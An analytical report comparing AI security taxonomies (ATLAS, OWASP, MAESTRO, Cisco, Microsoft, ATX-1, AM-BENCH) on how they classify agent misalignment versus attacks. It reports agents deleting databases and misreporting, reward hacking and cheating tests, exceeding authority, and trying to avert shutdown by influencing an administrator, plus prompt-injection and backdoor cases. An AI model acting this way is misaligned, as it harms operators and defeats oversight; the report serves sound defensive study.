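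Treating the agent as the adversary is less strange from the gym's point of view. ATLAS has a technique, borrowed from ATT&CK, for exploiting a weakness in a program that anyone on the internet can reach. Andrew's agent did that to the booking system, although the entry would describe only what happened to the gym, not the agent's reasons. Others have proposed matrices that treat the agent as the adversary throughout.

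### Coverage of misalignment

ATLAS does worse on the first three coverage questions than OWASP's lists or MAESTRO. No technique names misaligned behaviour. The definitions also depend on an adversary, although a few only indirectly. For example, Reputational Harm describes only a loss of public trust, but it is a sub-technique of External Harms, which begins with adversaries abusing their access to a system.

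The first 45 case studies also all involve an attacker. They comprise 31 exercises and 14 incidents, and each lists an actor, even if only as "unknown". A mistake can appear in ATLAS, but as an opportunity that somebody used. For example, one incident began with a configuration error at the facial recognition company Clearview AI that let anybody register for access to its private source code. The case study lists the security researchers who got in as the actor.

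The argument for keeping this restriction is that it makes the entries precise. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS accepts weaker evidence, since some of its techniques have worked only in research. Even so, each one describes something an analyst can look for or a tester can try. In July 2026, MITRE split the poisoning of an agent's tools into three sub-techniques, based on whether the malicious content is in the tool's description, its code or its responses. It also excluded legitimate tools that fetch malicious data from elsewhere. With distinctions this specific, two analysts who examined the same incident would probably choose the same entry.

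Analysts would be less likely to agree about misalignment. If MITRE added a technique for agents that pursue the wrong objective, they would have to judge why an agent acted as well as what it did, and the reason is often unclear from the logs.

But analysts already have to decide whether there was an adversary, which can be difficult too. In eight of the 14 incidents, the actor is unknown. This is normal in security work, where an intruder's methods are often clear long before anyone learns who the intruder was. With agents, it creates a new risk that analysts will look for an attacker who does not exist. For example, if an agent deletes a database and the logs show no outside instruction, an analyst would still find a matching technique in ATLAS and could spend days searching for the attacker.

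On balance, the restriction is reasonable for a catalogue of adversary behaviour, which is how MITRE presents ATLAS. But companies may treat it as a complete list of what can go wrong. Zenity suggests that organisations assess their AI security partly by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques their monitoring covers. The building firm could score 100% and still have no check for an agent that pays old accounts to improve its figures. Zenity also advises security leaders to ask what happens if an agent behaves unexpectedly, but they could not learn that from the score.

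## Expert votes, incident records and other evidence behind the categories

MITRE's maturity grades tell a security team whether an attack has worked only in research or also in a real incident. OWASP's lists and MAESTRO have no such grades, so their readers have to work out what each category rests on. Most of the evidence is of four kinds:

- Expert judgement is the opinion of people who attack, defend or study these systems.
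- A laboratory demonstration produces a behaviour under conditions that researchers have set up.
- A disclosed vulnerability is a published flaw in a product. Many have a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of such flaws.
- Recorded harm is an account of damage in real use, such as the loss of PocketOS's database.

| Evidence | What it can show about misalignment | What it cannot show |
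|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | That practitioners take the risk seriously, even before it has done damage | Whether it happens, or how often |
| Laboratory demonstration | That a model misbehaves when nobody attacks it, and under which conditions | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Disclosed vulnerability | Which weaknesses a misaligned agent could use | Why an agent used one |
| Recorded harm | That an agent did damage in real use | Usually the cause, unless somebody kept the agent's logs and reasoning |

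Laboratory work is currently the strongest of these kinds of evidence about misalignment. Researchers know that nobody attacked the model, and they can rerun a task with one condition changed, which a company can't do after losing a database. Phan and colleagues, for example, found that rewording one sentence of a chess task sharply reduced cheating.

### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on language models and is older than its separate Top 10 for agents. The August 2026 edition combines expert judgement with records of vulnerabilities and harm. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing this edition.

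Practitioners' votes alone decided the earlier rankings. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out. For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail for classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to assign a risk.

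The vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but they wanted the data to move an entry by a tier where it clearly contradicted the vote.

The incident record contradicted the vote most clearly on two risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, and it kept that place, although on incidents alone it would have fallen out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh.

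Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti gives the formula OWASP used to combine the two sources. The simplest would be a weighted average of ranks. The ranks below are invented to illustrate this, and a lower score means a higher place on the list.

| Invented example | Rank in the vote | Rank in the record | Score with the vote at three quarters | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A risk that worries few voters but causes many incidents | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 5.5 |
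| A risk that worries most voters but causes few incidents | 1 | 11 | 3.5 | 6 |

The voters' favourite stays well ahead when the vote carries three quarters of the weight, but the order reverses when the weights are equal. The choice of weights can therefore affect the ranking as much as the 6,639 incidents do.

OWASP's method was probably more complicated than this. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on only one risk, sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If both sources placed it second, its average would be 2. Prompt injection was outside the top ten on incidents and could not score better than 3.5, so it should have finished behind sensitive information disclosure. OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, so that a big lead in the vote counted for more. Or it may have made an allowance for prompt injection because it thought the incident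 record understated the risk, and a large enough allowance would have kept prompt injection in place regardless of the incident data.

### What the high rank of misinformation means

OWASP uses "misinformation" for false, incomplete or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. Infosecurity Magazine lists its causes as hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data, none of which needs an attacker. The record is therefore good evidence that failures without an attacker are common and that practitioners underrate them.

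It is much weaker evidence about misalignment, because an agent that hallucinates can still have the right objective. Some misaligned behaviour is probably counted as misinformation, though. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of a missing article because the scoring code checked only the format. An incident report would have described the result as false content, and a classifier reading that report would have had no reason to choose any category but misinformation.

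Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, has a similar limitation. It covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, so it doesn't require an attacker either. Andrew's agent, which could cancel strangers' gym reservations, would fit. But the causes OWASP gives are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. These describe what the owner and others let the agent do, so a misaligned agent and a confused one with the same access would produce identical entries.

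OWASP still presents its ten risks as parts of an attack. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to the list, describes a three-ring diagram in the official document. The outer ring holds the ways in, the middle ring holds weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre holds the final impact. A hallucination that leads directly to a wrong payment has an impact but no attacker entering through the outer ring.

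### Why the record contains so few prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low count of injection incidents to security teams fighting injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The explanation has some merit. If a building firm strips hidden text out of its invoices, an attack that relies on white text never becomes an incident.

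But the vote and the incident record together can't confirm the explanation. A high incident count would have seemed to justify ranking prompt injection first, and OWASP treats a low count as compatible with the same ranking. Confirming the explanation would take other data, such as logs of blocked attempts or a comparison showing that injections succeed far more often at companies with weak defences.

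A trend over time would also help, because if defences are responsible, recorded injections should have risen at first and then fallen as the defences spread. David C says SQL injection roughly followed that course, peaking around 2010, though even those counts could mislead. In January 2015 a news story claimed that SQL injection vulnerabilities had surged to their highest level in three years. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, objected that the figures came from CVE data, which are not guaranteed to include every published flaw.

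Several people close to the subject rate the defences less highly. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor whose conference talk Poireault reported, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Invicti itself describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route, so defences can hardly explain a low count there.

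A flaw can also be well known and heavily defended against, yet still common in the databases. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 10,777 vulnerabilities under the general class for injection flaws in ordinary software, which developers have known about for decades. That total covers far more software than OWASP's corpus, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but it gives reason to doubt that defensive effort alone would push a risk out of the top ten.

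A narrower version of OWASP's explanation is more convincing. A company may be unable to stop a model from following hidden instructions, but it can prevent the model from accessing anything valuable. Injections would then succeed fairly often but seldom do enough harm for anyone to report. This would fit both Wilson's remarks and the low count.

There are at least four rival explanations, and each could be checked:

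- The classifiers may have filed injections under their results. EchoLeak, the hidden prompt that made Copilot leak data, could count as prompt injection or as disclosure of sensitive information. Someone could reread a sample of the records and note the cause and the result separately.
- Vendors may not register injections as vulnerabilities, because every language model is susceptible and there is no single flaw to fix. Researchers could compare the injections they reported to vendors with the CVE numbers that resulted.
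- Victims may not notice. The building firm could easily record the fraudster's invoice as ordinary fraud if nobody looked for white text. Investigators could re-examine a set of such frauds.
- Attackers may prefer older methods, such as phishing, that still work well. In that case, attempts would be rare even against companies with no defences.

The classification problem is the likeliest to be large, since OWASP treats injection elsewhere as a cause of many other risks.

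### What vulnerability databases leave out

Vulnerability databases record flaws in products, and a misaligned action may not involve one. In the gym case, the booking system had a flaw that let one customer cancel another's reservation. The system's maker could register and fix that flaw, but the agent's decision to use it would not get its own entry, so a researcher who later searched the database would find nothing about the agent.

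The building firm's payment into an old account would leave even less of a record, because the firm lost $48,000 without any product malfunctioning. Such payments would not add to the number of registered vulnerabilities, however often agents made them.

OWASP's corpus is better than this because it includes a database of harm, but its ranking depends partly on how many entries each database happened to contribute. Hallucinations rarely receive CVE numbers, so most of the misinformation records probably came from the harm database. More records from that database might have pushed misinformation even higher. Without any, it might have ranked near the bottom, as it did in the vote.

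New reporting laws could widen the gap between records of attacks and records of misalignment. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, points out that the law governs products, not how companies deploy agents. The law will therefore produce more records of attacks on flawed software, but a company whose agent pursues a bad goal will have nothing to report under it.

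The word "incident" can also cover more than actual breaches. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a public dataset that maps its 7,725 entries to OWASP's lists, ATLAS and MAESTRO. It is about as large as OWASP's corpus, though there is no evidence that OWASP used it. It counts real breaches as incidents, but also published vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers have demonstrated and findings from authorised testing. It even has an entry for each probe in garak, NVIDIA's tool for scanning language models for weaknesses, although a probe is a test that somebody could run and need not have harmed anyone.

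The same dataset excludes harms from bias or unfairness unless they also have a security element, such as stolen data. This rule is sensible for a security dataset, and labels on the entries show how carefully they were vetted. But if an analyst counted the entries to find out whether agents fail mostly through attacks, the inclusion rules would largely determine the answer.

The evidence is also partly circular. The dataset includes all of ATLAS's case studies and OWASP's own incident round-ups, then maps the entries to ATLAS and OWASP categories. Some incidents that appear to support a category are therefore ones its publisher had already chosen as examples.

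### The evidence about agents

OWASP published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the new one cites vulnerabilities, breach reports and vendors' advisories (published notices of security flaws in their own software) for nearly every category of risk.

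OWASP tracked 53 agent projects, of which 28 were coding agents. These five had the most advisories:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n, a platform for automating workflows | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

The advisory counts in the table show that agents contain plenty of ordinary software flaws, which supports MAESTRO's approach of examining every layer. They do not show which projects are most dangerous. A project can have many advisories because its code is poor, because it has more users and more researchers examining it, or because its maintainers disclose flaws that others fix quietly. A project with no advisories might be safe or might never have been properly inspected.

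OWASP's evidence for supply chain compromise goes well beyond expert opinion because it includes real attacks. In March 2026, attackers placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a component that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. People downloaded the altered version nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. Another attacker published fifteen harmless versions of an email connector called postmark-mcp, then added one line of code that stole data.

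OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its Top 10 for agents, but injection had too few incidents to make the top ten in the LLM list, published two months later. The two findings measure different things. The mapping records OWASP's judgement that injection can lead to a risk, so a single attack could be relevant to several categories, while a count by category may include the same attack only once. The mapping therefore doesn't show that injection causes 60% of incidents.

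The case without an attacker is again Replit. Help Net Security gives more detail than OWASP's other documents. The agent had explicit instructions to change nothing, but it deleted the database, made up thousands of records and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. OWASP uses the case to argue that safety and security teams should work together. This is the same single incident that supports ASI10 in the agent list, so its appearance in a second OWASP document isn't further evidence about misalignment.

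### How independent the frameworks are

Many of the same people and companies worked on more than one of OWASP's lists, MAESTRO and ATLAS. Finding the same threat in all three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three unconnected groups had each found it.

Zenity is the best documented example. It supplied techniques and case studies to ATLAS, and its people contributed to OWASP's threat list and served on the review board for the agent Top 10. In OWASP's press release for the 2026 LLM list, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury praises the higher rank of excessive agency because it "tells enterprises where to start". Zenity sells agent security, so it has a commercial interest in enterprises starting there.

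Some people have also worked on more than one of these projects. Huang, for example, worked on both MAESTRO and OWASP's threat list. Ron F. Del Rosario, whom OWASP names as a leader of its initiative for the LLM list, also helped introduce the Top 10 for agents, including in a magazine article with John Sotiropoulos and five others in AI Cyber (2026).

Wilson is both a leader of the LLM list and an executive at the security company Exabeam. Constantin advises readers to keep both roles in mind when reading Wilson's recommendations. Four more companies, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, became sponsors of OWASP's AI security project in September 2026. The project also publishes a directory of the AI security market. Companies in that market therefore help fund, write and promote the guidance their customers use.

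The categories could still be right. People who attack agents for a living know a lot about how to do it, and outsiders can test a published demonstration regardless of who paid for it. Some of the advice would also earn a vendor little. Wilson recommends giving agents read-only tools and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and the building firm could do both without buying anything.

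Citations between frameworks need similar care. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks. Such a table, called a crosswalk, saves work for a company that has to report under several of them. But the nine come from only four organisations: three from OWASP itself, three from MITRE, two from NIST and one from the Cloud Security Alliance. A match between two categories means that somebody judged them to be similar, and it adds no new incident or experiment to either.

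Commercial interest probably explains little of the frameworks' weak coverage of misalignment. A company that sells agent monitoring could market it against both misaligned agents and attackers, so it would gain if the frameworks covered both. The contributors' shared background in security is a better explanation, since people with the same training can overlook the same risk without any motive to do so. OWASP, MAESTRO and ATLAS all lack an entry for agents gaming a metric, but because of that shared background, their agreement is poor evidence that the risk is small.

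## Taxonomies that give misalignment its own category

Cisco's framework had mostly covered attackers before the company added a category in 2026 for agents that game a metric. Microsoft, the company AEGIS Operations and a group of academic researchers have also classified failures that can happen without an attacker, but they sort them in quite different ways.

### Cisco's autonomy failures

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) set out the first version of the framework. It had 19 objectives, defined as "high-level attacker goals", with 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques beneath them. It also listed 25 kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and hallucinations, which a model can produce without an attack. The report's definition of AI safety mentioned alignment with human values, but none of the objectives covered an agent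 that took a harmful action by itself.

Nine months later, Cisco released a second version, which it explains in *Evolving With Agentic Risk*. Goal Hijacking (OB-001) now covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks, because researchers often disagreed about which of the two an attack was. Merging the two freed the number OB-002 for a new objective, Agentic Autonomy Failures, in which an agent goes off course "without an identifiable external instruction". This objective has three techniques and eight sub-techniques.

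| Technique | What the agent does | How it could happen at the building firm |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency | Acts beyond its authority, for instance by skipping an approval | The agent pays a large bill without waiting for the finance manager |
| Goal Drift | Adds unauthorised work, swaps its goal for another or wears down its own limits | The agent renews its own subscription |
| Reward Hacking | Makes the work look successful, for instance by gaming a metric | The agent pays an old account so that it can close the bill |

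The payment to Harlow Transport fits none of these, because the agent stayed within its authority and was trying to do what the manager asked.

Cisco applies the new objective to two incidents. One matches the Replit case, which Cisco classifies as Excessive Agency because the agent exceeded its authority and ignored an instruction to stop making changes. Cisco does not include the agent's false report afterwards among its reasons, though it is the strongest sign of misalignment.

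The other is the OpenAI case that Huang analysed, in which agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and got around network controls. Independent reviewers found that many of the agents recognised the activity was out of scope but kept looking for ways to influence the program that scored the test. Cisco classes this as Reward Hacking combined with Excessive Agency, and gives no incident for Goal Drift.

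### When the logs do not show the instruction

Cisco counts behaviour as Goal Drift only if the agent adopts a materially different objective without an identifiable outside instruction. If a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced the new objective, Cisco classifies the behaviour as Goal Hijacking. Cisco separates the two because companies need different controls for each.

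The phrase "materially different" is open to interpretation, but two examples in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) help clarify it. An agent fixing a login bug is refining its task if it also updates a related security library, but has drifted if it moves on to speeding up unrelated database queries. By that standard, the payment agent that searched the archive had not drifted, because it was still trying to close a bill.

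In the paper, it also matters whether an authenticated source authorised the change. Cisco's rule would benefit from the same condition because, read literally, it classifies the finance manager as a hijacker for giving the agent a new job.

Missing evidence is a harder problem. Suppose that in March a fraudster emails the building firm a brochure containing hidden instructions. The agent reads them and saves a note to its memory, written in its own words, that the firm wants to build up credit with a plant-hire company. In June, the agent starts sending that company deposits that nobody ordered. The firm deletes the text of incoming emails after 60 days, so an investigator finds the deposits and the note but not the instructions.

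Under Cisco's rule, the investigator would probably call this Goal Drift, although a fraudster caused it. The firm might then complain to the model's developer and give the agent stricter limits but do nothing about hidden text in emails, so the fraudster could use the same trick again. The rule would also distort comparisons between companies, because those that kept the fewest records would tend to report the most Goal Drift.

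An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and blame an outside message for misalignment. An agent that reads hundreds of emails a day has nearly always read something that could pass for an instruction, such as a colleague's complaint that the bills need clearing "whatever it takes". *AgentDoG2* (2026), which classifies risks in long agent tasks, has a similar category for drift that comes from within the agent. It applies only where the agent's goals and limits were clear and there was "no dominant external manipulation". The colleague's complaint therefore wouldn't automatically rule out this category, but the investigator would have to judge how much it had influenced the agent.

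*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) sets a stricter standard for agentic misalignment. An analyst must trace the new objective to the agent itself, and failing to find an outside source isn't enough. This is a better principle, but it might not help with the June deposits, which trace back to a note the agent wrote.

A third label, "undetermined", would help more. The firm could apply it to the deposits and reserve Goal Drift for cases where it still has everything the agent read, including whatever went into its memory. It could also delete the note from a copy of the system and rerun the June tasks several times. If the deposits stopped, the note was probably the cause, and the firm could investigate where the note came from.

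Even complete logs would not expose the backdoor. The first version of Cisco's framework listed poisoned training data and backdoors among its techniques, but an analyst who saw only the firm's records would have little reason to choose them.

### Cisco's constitutions

To make its labels more consistent, Cisco writes what it calls a constitution for each technique. Each constitution is a specification of more than 300 lines, with a decision flowchart, worked examples and rulings on hard cases. A language model reads the whole document every time it classifies a conversation.

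Cisco tested this on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Two leading models disagreed on up to 66 of every 1,000 conversations when they had only a paragraph-long definition, and on fewer than three when they had a constitution. This is good evidence that detailed rules make models more consistent, but Cisco did not test Goal Drift, where the deciding fact may be missing from the record. Two models could read the building firm's incomplete logs and agree on the wrong answer.

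The constitutions are more useful for judging how an agent behaved over a whole task. Cisco distinguishes an agent that goes briefly off course and corrects itself from one that continues towards harm. Human intervention doesn't count as self-correction. A full and verified rollback may remove the label that describes the outcome, but the agent's breach of its authority stays on the record. For example, if the building firm's bank returned the $48,000, the record would still show that the agent had paid an account that had failed a check.

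### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft published its taxonomy in April 2025. Its AI Red Team led the project. The same team worked with MITRE and 11 other organisations in 2020 on the matrix that became ATLAS.

Microsoft's team built its taxonomy by cataloguing failures it had found in the company's own agents, then asking research, security and product groups across the company to check and refine the list. It also interviewed outside practitioners who were building agents (*New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, adds that the team reviewed code and threat models and considered designs still in development.

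The 27 failure modes fall into four groups.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 4, such as loss of an organisation's knowledge | 6, such as agent impersonation |
| Already seen in other AI systems | 7, such as misinterpretation of instructions | 10, such as memory poisoning |

Microsoft defines a security failure as one that results in a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, and a safety failure as one that typically harms users or society. Neither definition requires an attacker, so the security category includes some failures that involve no attacker, such as excessive agency. In Microsoft's example, a manager asks an AI agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent has full access to the personnel system and dismisses the employee without consulting the manager.

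Bryan and colleagues treat misalignment as an effect rather than as one of the 27 failure modes. They define it as an agent pursuing a purpose that its user or creator did not want. They say it can result from an attack or arise benignly from problems with data or models. Their definition is close to the one this report uses.

They apply it unevenly, though. They list misalignment as a possible effect of all six new security failures, whose examples all involve a threat actor, but of none of the four new safety failures. One of those four covers agents that put their objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems. In the example, an agent that has to add entries to a database deletes all the existing ones because the database is running out of space. That is a clear case of misalignment, but the only effects they list for this failure are harm to users and loss of trust.

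This may be partly because they left out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless agents add something new. A security team can still use the entry about the database, but won't find it by looking for misalignment.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes. Six describe attacks, including Goal Hijacking, which Microsoft defines in terms of adversarial instructions. The seventh is an agent revealing details of its design, which matters mainly because it helps attackers.

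Microsoft describes the first version of its taxonomy as "largely forward-looking" and bases the second on 12 months of red team work. The second version has better evidence, but red teams play the attacker, so the evidence is about attacks and doesn't cover how often agents go wrong when nobody provokes them. The weakness the team exploited most consistently was that human approval could be bypassed, sometimes by wearing people down with requests.

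### ATX-1 and the agent as the source of the threat

AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026) borrows the structure of MITRE's catalogues but treats the agent, rather than an adversary, as the source of the threat. AEGIS argues that the threat in both ATT&CK and ATLAS comes from a human adversary. ATX-1 covers agents that do harm because they can do more than they are authorized to do. In its main example, an agent deletes emails because its tools allow it, although nobody with the authority to order the deletion has done so.

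AEGIS is right about ATLAS, where even the Deploy AI Agent technique starts with an adversary. ATX-1 therefore fills a gap, but its categories have little support.

AEGIS Operations LLC, the company that maintains ATX-1, also develops a protocol for controlling agents and a plugin for the coding agent Claude Code. The mitigations in ATX-1 map to that protocol. Most of the evidence for ATX-1 comes from a single study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which 20 researchers recorded 11 kinds of failure in live agents over two weeks. The rest comes from AEGIS's tests of its own plugin. These observations are real but are a narrow basis for a catalogue of 29 techniques.

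Some of the cases also conflict with the stated scope, which excludes outside adversaries. In one, an agent sent mass messages in response to a crafted prompt written falsely in the name of someone in authority. In another, it exported data because it followed instructions in a document. An analyst using ATLAS would probably class both as prompt injection. Even the agent that deleted emails was obeying a user, and its mistake was obeying the wrong person.

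ATX-1 is mainly a taxonomy of agents that exceed their authority. These include many misaligned agents, as well as agents that are obedient, confused or under attack.

### AM-BENCH and the fraud triangle

Zhang and colleagues classify misalignment by the circumstances in which it occurs. They adapt the fraud triangle, a model from criminology with roots in Donald Cressey's 1953 study of embezzlers. In this model, people commit fraud when they face pressure, see an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. For example, a bookkeeper might have gambling debts, have sole control of the accounts and believe the money is only a loan.

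| In the fraud triangle | In AM-BENCH |
|---|---|
| Pressure | A threat to the agent's continued operation, current goal, reasoning ability, tools or resources |
| Opportunity | A chance for reward hacking, deception, gaming an evaluation, evading controls, sabotage, influencing people or manipulating the development of AI systems |
| Rationalisation | Four yes-or-no questions about the agent's written reasoning |

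The four questions are whether the agent noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that using it would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. Zhang and colleagues replaced rationalisation with reasoning because some agents misbehave without appearing to understand the situation.

Each of the five threats has one scenario in each of seven industries, for a total of 35. Ten models each went through every scenario 25 times. In one scenario, an office assistant called ARIA learns from its email that it will be shut down on 8 May, and discovers that an administrator could extend its trial. The scenario tests whether ARIA tries to influence the administrator improperly. ARIA is told in its instructions that it is working in a live environment, and it gets one more chance to act after it finishes its tasks.

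Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged the results and counted ambiguous behaviour as compliant. A human expert checked 105 responses. Agreement between the two was 0.79 on misbehaviour and 0.68 on reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also removed the threat or the planted opportunity to see what difference each made.

| Model | Misbehaved with both (%) | With the threat only (%) | With the opportunity only (%) |
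|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 14.1 | 35.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 misbehaved more often than the full model, which matters to companies that choose a cheap model for routine office work. In the two direct comparisons between generations, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than 4.5.

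### How far the fraud analogy goes

The analogy is useful for explaining why the same agent behaves well in one setting and badly in another, and companies can act on it. In seven of the ten models, the opportunity alone produced more misbehaviour than the threat alone. For Grok 4.20, opportunity alone produced almost as much as both together. The building firm can't easily keep every email about cancelled subscriptions away from its agent, but it can stop the agent from paying for subscriptions.

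However, the results fit the triangle only loosely. Its three conditions are supposed to be necessary, so removing one should prevent the misconduct. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still misbehaved in about a third of runs when either the threat or the planted opportunity was missing. This may be because an agent with email and other tools can find opportunities the researchers did not plant.

Zhang and colleagues found near-zero rates of agentic misalignment without either condition, and conclude that it doesn't occur spontaneously. Their test is too limited to support that conclusion, because the assigned tasks were trivially simple. Phan and colleagues gave agents hard tasks, and many cheated with no threat to their operation. Task difficulty may itself be a kind of pressure, which Zhang and colleagues suggest studying in future work.

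The analogy also assumes that the agent in some sense wants to keep running, as a bookkeeper in debt wants to avoid ruin. Without that motive, a planned shutdown puts no pressure on the agent. Zhang and colleagues base their five threats on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently capable agents will value things like survival and resources because these help with almost any goal. The scores are compatible with that thesis, but also with a model that has learned from fiction how an AI facing shutdown is supposed to behave and imitates that behavior.

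Some scenarios involve little self-interest. In one, a hospital agent called HELIX has instructions to put patients' safety first, but a new policy limits the clinical detail in its referrals. It can get a case more scrutiny by sending confidential information through a channel it isn't supposed to use. If it did, it would be breaking the rules to pursue the goal the hospital gave it. An investigator who looked for personal gain would misunderstand the case, and the hospital might never notice that its two instructions conflicted.

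The threats and opportunities are therefore more useful as a list of circumstances to check than as an account of what an agent wants.

### What an analyst needs to know

The four taxonomies classify events by different criteria, so one event can fit into each of them. The building firm's hidden subscription payment shows how much they differ in the information needed to classify an event.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts on | What the analyst must know | The hidden subscription payment |
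|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Cause first, then behaviour | Whether anything outside the agent introduced the objective | Goal Drift, if no instruction turns up |
| Microsoft | The kind of harm, and whether the failure is new with agents | What was damaged, and how | No close match; misalignment is an effect |
| ATX-1 | Behaviour compared with authority | What the agent was allowed to do, and on whose orders | An agent exceeding its authority |
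| AM-BENCH | Circumstances | What the agent had read, and what it was able to do | A threat to its operation and a chance to deceive |

Harm is usually the easiest to establish, because the firm can see that the money is gone. What the agent was authorized to do should be nearly as easy to establish if the firm wrote it down. The cause may take weeks to find, so the firm should record the harm and the breach of authority immediately and assign Cisco's label after examining the logs. AM-BENCH's dimensions are most useful before an incident, when the firm can list the threats its agent might read about and the opportunities within the agent's reach.

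One advantage of sorting by cause is that Cisco's taxonomy has a place for cases where investigators cannot find an attacker. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy published in the same month as Cisco's update, includes strategic and deceptive misalignment only where an adversary induced it, someone deliberately implanted it, or it is exploitable as a security failure. This keeps ordinary alignment failures from being mistaken for attacks. But if the building firm used that taxonomy and could not find the March email, the June deposits might not be recorded at all. Under Cisco's rule, they would be recorded with the wrong label, which a later investigator could correct.

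## Coverage tested on threat inventories and real incidents

Invented cases such as the June deposits can expose a weak definition, but whoever invents a case also chooses how difficult to make it. A fairer test uses a long inventory of threats compiled by other people, or incidents that really happened.

### Scores against 193 threats

In March 2026, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scored 16 frameworks against one inventory of threats. Crew Scaler, an American organisation, wrote the paper in response to NIST's request for evidence on agent security. To build the inventory, the team first described in 86 chapters how companies build systems of several agents. A generative AI model then proposed about 1,700 threats to the parts described. One reviewer, who held an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI, removed or corrected the weak ones. The team grouped the threats into 193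 items in nine categories.

The study scored each framework 1, 2 or 3 on every item. A 1 means minimal guidance, a 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and a 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. An item counts as covered if the framework scores at least 2 on it.

| Framework | Items covered (%) | Items with a direct mitigation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's documents on agents | 65.3 | 14.5 |
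| A generative AI toolkit from the US Department of Defense | 62.2 | 4.7 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services authors | 62.2 | 3.1 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8 | 9.8 |
| The US Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines (the lowest score) | 6.2 | 0 |

The study does not score MAESTRO separately. It treats MAESTRO as one of five documents in OWASP's suite, so the results don't show how a team using only MAESTRO would do.

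The ATLAS score is out of date. The study describes a catalogue with 14 tactics and cites the spring 2025 release, but MITRE added nearly all of the agent-specific techniques from September 2025 onwards. The current version would probably score higher.

The frameworks' ranking also depends on what the study counts as coverage. OWASP covers 126 of the 193 items, but only 28 of them with a direct mitigation. If only direct mitigations counted, OWASP would still rank first, but ATLAS, with 19, would rise from fourth place to second.

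The weakest category was non-determinism, meaning that an agent can behave differently when given the same input twice. The 16 frameworks averaged 1.231 on it, and even the best of them, the Defense Department's toolkit, averaged only 1.68. Data leakage came next with 1.340, followed by trust exploitation with 1.369. The strongest category, memory poisoning, averaged only 1.578.

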